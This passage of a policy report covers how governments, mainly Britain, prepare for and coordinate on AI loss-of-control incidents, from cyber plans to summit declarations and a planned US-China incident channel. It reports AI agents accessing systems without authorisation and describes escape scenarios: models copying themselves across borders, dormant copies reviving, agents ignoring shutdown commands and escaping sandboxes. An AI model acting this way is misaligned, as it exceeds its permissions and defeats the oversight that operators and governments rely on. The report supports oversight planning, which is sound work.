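The National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December, is a strategy for defending the wider economy against criminal and state-backed hackers. The government originally planned to publish it by the end of 2025. Its contents are not yet public, but Martin expects it to cover threats, growth and resilience. He also reports that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government may amend to cover loss of control, is not expected to be enforced until 2028.

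Plans against hackers are still useful, because an AI agent breaks in through the same flaws as a person. Britain has cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight, Infosecurity Magazine reports, but Australia's home affairs minister has said attackers now exploit a new flaw in about ten hours.

A security scare in October tested several abilities a government would need in a loss-of-control incident. AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and on 22 October governments and companies around the world took sites offline to protect them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In Britain, 32 government services went offline for a time. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports that the NCSC worked with OpenAI, whose technology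 had found the flaws. British officials showed that they could disconnect services quickly and reach a developer, but conditions were favourable because OpenAI knew what its technology had found and no agent was working against the officials.

Governments' contacts with AI developers will have to handle frequent incidents as well as occasional crises. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. If each victim deals with the company separately, no government will see the pattern. A central contact point could compare the cases and warn organisations that use the same software.

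Backup services are useful whatever causes a disruption. The Lords committee noted that nine retailers sell about 95% of Britain's food and that a cyberattack could quickly lead to a power cut, a transport shutdown and empty shelves. It wanted to keep broadcast television, which the government could use to reach people if it had to disconnect the internet to contain an AI system.

Cyber plans give no view inside a developer's own network and can mislead responders after an attack. Responders usually recover by cleaning the affected machines, restoring the data and reconnecting, but reconnecting too early could revive a dormant copy of the AI system elsewhere.

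Some cyber defences could add to the risk. Cyber Shield will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government and critical infrastructure. By the standards of Stix and colleagues, this is a high-stakes setting where agents have powerful tools and wide access. James Mackay of the security company MetaCompliance noted that nobody yet knows how far such tools will act without human oversight. The government could reduce the danger by letting the agents look for flaws everywhere but requiring a person to approve changes to essential systems.

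### Australia, Canada, the EU and South Korea

The evidence on other governments is thinner and mostly concerns testing and reporting rather than emergency response. These governments have taken steps that could become part of a response, as China has by listing AI security in its national emergency plan. A gap in this table does not mean that a government has no plan, since many emergency plans are secret.

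| Government | Closest step to emergency planning | Who has a role | Money | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Review of its response to the Medicare breach; planned duty on developers to notify the government | Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet; AI Safety Institute; planned regulator | Budget of the planned regulator not known | Place in risk planning; lead in an emergency; exercises |
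| Canada | Call by Mark Carney for countries to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents | AI Safety Institute | C$50 million for the institute, not specifically for emergencies | Place in risk planning; lead in an emergency; exercises |
| EU | Incident reports to the AI Office; proposal for a joint response to serious AI incidents | European Commission and member states | No sum known for the proposed joint response | Whether members will adopt the proposal; exercises |
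| South Korea | Legal duty on developers of very large systems to monitor and respond to incidents | Science ministry | No sum known for emergency response | Place in risk planning; the state's own response; exercises |

Australia has the most relevant experience, because its officials have dealt with a real case. The slow handling of OpenAI's email revealed a specific fault that they could fix without waiting for the planned law. As a simple rehearsal, they could send a realistic warning to the same public inbox late on a Friday and time how long it takes to reach someone who can disconnect a server.

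Canada is funding work to study AI and make it safer. Its institute could help identify what an escaped model was doing, but that would leave open who could order a Canadian data centre to shut the model down. South Korea's law addresses what developers must do, but if a company's own arrangements failed, the science ministry would need its own powers and technical staff.

The EU's power to withdraw a model from its market would do little to stop copies already running on servers in several member states. National authorities would have to act at almost the same time, because an agent cut off in one country could keep running in another. The joint arrangement that Estonia and Finland have proposed could help if it gave one team the authority to request shutdowns in all member states at once. If it only let the 27 governments exchange information, the agent would have until the slowest government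 acted to move elsewhere.

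## What governments have agreed with one another

National plans can't contain an AI agent that copies itself from one country to another. Since 2023 governments have adopted several joint texts on frontier AI, some of which mention the danger of losing control. None of the texts requires a government to warn another when an AI system escapes.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published shortly before the Bletchley summit, lists loss of control among the risks the summit would cover. The Bletchley Declaration is more guarded, referring to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it, as did the European Union. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to keep meeting. They did both, and the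 International AI Safety Report is the most useful result.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement that describes models with a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying themselves. China took part in the talks but did not sign. The ministers also wanted proposals by the next summit on when a model's risks become severe. Sixteen companies made their own safety commitments in Seoul and four joined later, according to METR.

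The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, backed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that does not name loss of control. Britain and the United States refused to sign. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes a broader turn that year from safety towards innovation, national self-reliance and competition. Four months after Paris, the G7 leaders issued a statement on "AI for prosperity".

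More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration in February 2026, this time including the United States, China and Britain. It has the widest support of any of the summit statements but requires very little of its signatories. It deals mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and treats security in general terms. The Seoul statement describes loss of control most precisely, but China did not sign it.

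### The network of AI institutes

The institutes that test AI models have had an international network since 2024. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia as founding members. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since created institutes, though that doesn't by itself make them members.

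The network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name is weak evidence that its work has changed, because Britain's institute replaced "safety" with "security" in 2025 and has continued to test whether models would sabotage research or escape their sandboxes.

The network's promises have been modest, but it has kept at least one. In April 2026 Britain said that at the July meeting it would publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK Collaborates on Global AI Security Efforts* (2026). The AI Security Institute's account of that meeting includes guidance on running evaluations, including which logs to keep. Singapore's institute contributed a paper on testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, which matters for agents because they use tools.

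### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess evidence without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to approve the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

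The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres, who had just named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, urged AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel. It needs their cooperation because it has no power to demand a company's data.

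Two days later, the Security Council heard warnings from AI companies, as France had arranged, but took no decision. The Council is the only UN body that can bind every member state, and the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

### Two September texts that point in different directions

On 2 September, the G20's technology ministers, meeting in North Carolina, endorsed an American proposal, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which asks governments to design policies that "intentionally promote innovation". According to MeriTalk, it covers six areas: innovation policy, AI in the public sector, workforce training, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. Control of AI is not one of them, although the ministers' accompanying statement mentions protecting people from risks.

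Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that every G20 member, including China and Russia, agreed to a non-binding document that advises against creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters at the meeting that governments should regulate actual harm, not "theoretical and hypothetical harm". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the ministers to set up safety tests, according to The Indian Express's *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*.

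Nineteen days later, Finland and Norway launched a statement with nearly the opposite emphasis. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) declares that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Its supporters want companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain levels of capability.

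The text has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Press reports often miscount this as 22 countries. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch, and the text neither creates an agency nor specifies which capabilities would trigger a meeting.

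Australia, Canada and Germany backed both texts, which are compatible only because the Call asks governments to explore a new institution, not to create one. But ten weeks after endorsing the Carolina Principles, which discourage new AI regulators, Australia announced a new AI regulator. This suggests that the Principles will not stop a government that wants to act, and that the Call will not make a reluctant government act.

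| Text | Supporters | Notable absences | How it treats loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among the leading AI powers | "Issues of control" |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Models that evade human oversight |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, Britain | Not named |
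| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations | None among the leading AI powers | Not named |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | All G20 members | None in the G20 | Not one of the six areas |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | United States, China, Britain, France | AI must stay under human control |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | France and others | Japan | Evaluations should cover it |

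### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced on 25 September that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. At the White House the day before, Xi Jinping called on both countries to ensure that AI "is always under human control" (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

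In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel should let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to share best practice on testing models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The talks had not yet taken place on 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

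The channel has no staff or threshold, so it is still only a plan. Its advantage over the Call for Control is that it involves the two governments with authority over most frontier developers. Canada may offer another way to reach the Chinese government. Mark Carney signed the Call and has discussed a possible AI framework with Xi, but his public account of that conversation does not mention a Chinese commitment.

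### Britain's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to adopt the Manchester Compact at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September he offered Britain as an honest broker, and diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reports that he promised to seek a single set of global principles and standards. His four guardrails (human control, transparency, independent verification and public benefit) largely overlap with the Call for Control, which Britain did not sign. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the government feared formal agreements might alienate the White House.

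Politico later reported, according to a Greek news site, that Britain plans to first seek agreement on technical standards, which AI companies could largely enforce themselves. It would later seek a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. AISI is due to publish its proposed standards before the Miami summit, according to IBTimes UK. Andrew Strait, who led the institute's work on societal resilience until August, expects something short of full standards, which would take years to develop.

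Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, yet he hopes leaders will sign the agreement that month. Jonathan Black, a former British negotiator at the G20, expects the talks that shape the agreement to run from this winter to March. If AI research does speed up substantially in 2027, the first stage may be the only one that arrives in time.

Carney welcomed the initiative on 1 December and said Canada was ready to work with Britain and its G20 partners, El Balad reports. Norway's prime minister, whose country is not a G20 member, had already said he would like Britain to take up the Call during its presidency, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. But a Labour MP told Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20, and Tim Clement-Jones,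 a Liberal Democrat peer who follows AI closely, thought the four principles needed a great deal of work.

G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). They are due to consider formally adopting the Carolina Principles. Politico expects the war in Ukraine to dominate, with no separate session on AI, though British officials plan to raise the four guardrails privately. Donald Trump has said that Xi plans to come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), which would mean the leaders of both AI powers attend.

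### What a useful agreement would have to settle

Governments would first need a shared definition of an incident, and they could borrow one that American agencies have already written. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes voluntary guidance on AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' rules or human oversight. This definition depends on what the agent does, so it would cover an agent that ignored a shutdown command even if it did no damage. The guidance covers only training and evaluation, so an international version would have to add agents that customers use.

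The United States and China would also have to decide which incidents to report to each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would qualify under Triolo's criterion but not under Chan's. A low threshold catches early signs but could produce too many alerts for officials to handle, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents.

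Public health offers a model between the two. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A similar rule for AI would have covered the Medicare breach, which did little damage but was unexpected and crossed a border.

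A warning system also depends on national law. Triolo points out that before the United States and China could share news of serious incidents, each would need to require its own companies to report them to the government.

Independent checks raise a similar problem, because an agreement binds states but the models and records belong to companies. Britain proposes verification to the G20, but its government has no legal power to obtain access to a model, so it could not currently guarantee that a British developer would comply. Each participating government would need that power, and would have to decide whether to admit foreign evaluators or let its own institute run the checks and share the results. The second option is easier to accept, but other governments would then have to trust the institute.

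The rules for those checks must also keep up with the technology. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study based on 50 interviews with standards experts, concludes that international standards bodies are respected and thorough but struggle with the speed and complexity of AI. It recommends that they handle well-established issues and leave the newest technical questions to specialised partners. AISI could be one of those partners. It is writing its draft with industry, so other governments should check whether the companies have kept out anything that would inconvenience them.

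### Why agreement may fail

The American government is the largest obstacle. In September a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new oversight bodies for AI (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). Trump later wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press reports. Without American consent, foreign evaluators can't enter the companies that build most frontier models.

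Rivalry gives the United States and China a reason to keep quiet about their failures. Suppose that sending a warning costs a government $50 million in embarrassment and exposed secrets, and saves the other side $500 million. In any single case, the sender loses less by staying silent. But if both countries honour a warning channel, and each sends one warning a year and receives one, each is $450 million a year better off. If American developers caused ten incidents for every Chinese one, however, the United States would spend $500 million to save $500 million and gain nothing. The break-ins confirmed in 2026 all involved American companies, so this imbalance may be real, unless Chinese incidents have stayed hidden.

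The United States and China also distrust what the other says about safety. In the week of the North Carolina meeting, an account linked to Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology, and criticised Anthropic for withholding its best models from China. Verification would also be uneven, because anyone can download and test many Chinese models, whereas the leading American ones are closed.

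The G20 is also divided on other subjects. Its foreign ministers ended their October meeting in Atlanta without a joint text, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*. Even an existing hotline can go unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Why it may succeed

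The United States and China could each mistake an AI agent's accidental intrusion for a deliberate attack by the other, and neither would gain from that mistake. OpenAI's agents have turned up on American and Australian government sites, and an agent looking for Chinese statistics could end up on a Chinese server. A warning channel addresses this risk without requiring either country to slow down or reveal how its models work.

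Rival governments have made such agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until Sweden had detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, the Soviet Union and other governments had adopted a convention that requires early notification of nuclear accidents whose effects cross borders. Both agreements followed a severe scare, though, and radiation is much easier for a neighbouring country to detect than an AI agent is.

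The G20's record is mildly encouraging. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, reports that 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 never describe AI as a race or contest between countries. But polite language is easy to agree to, and the United States stayed away from the 2025 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join its declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. Still, China, Russia and Western governments have repeatedly agreed on wording about AI through the group.

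A smaller group could also start without the two powers. One person involved in the British discussions told Politico that Britain might need something like a coalition of the willing. Its members couldn't inspect an American training run, but they could tell one another about every intrusion they find in their own systems. This would give them an independent list to compare with what AI companies disclose. Australia had no such list after the Medicare breach.
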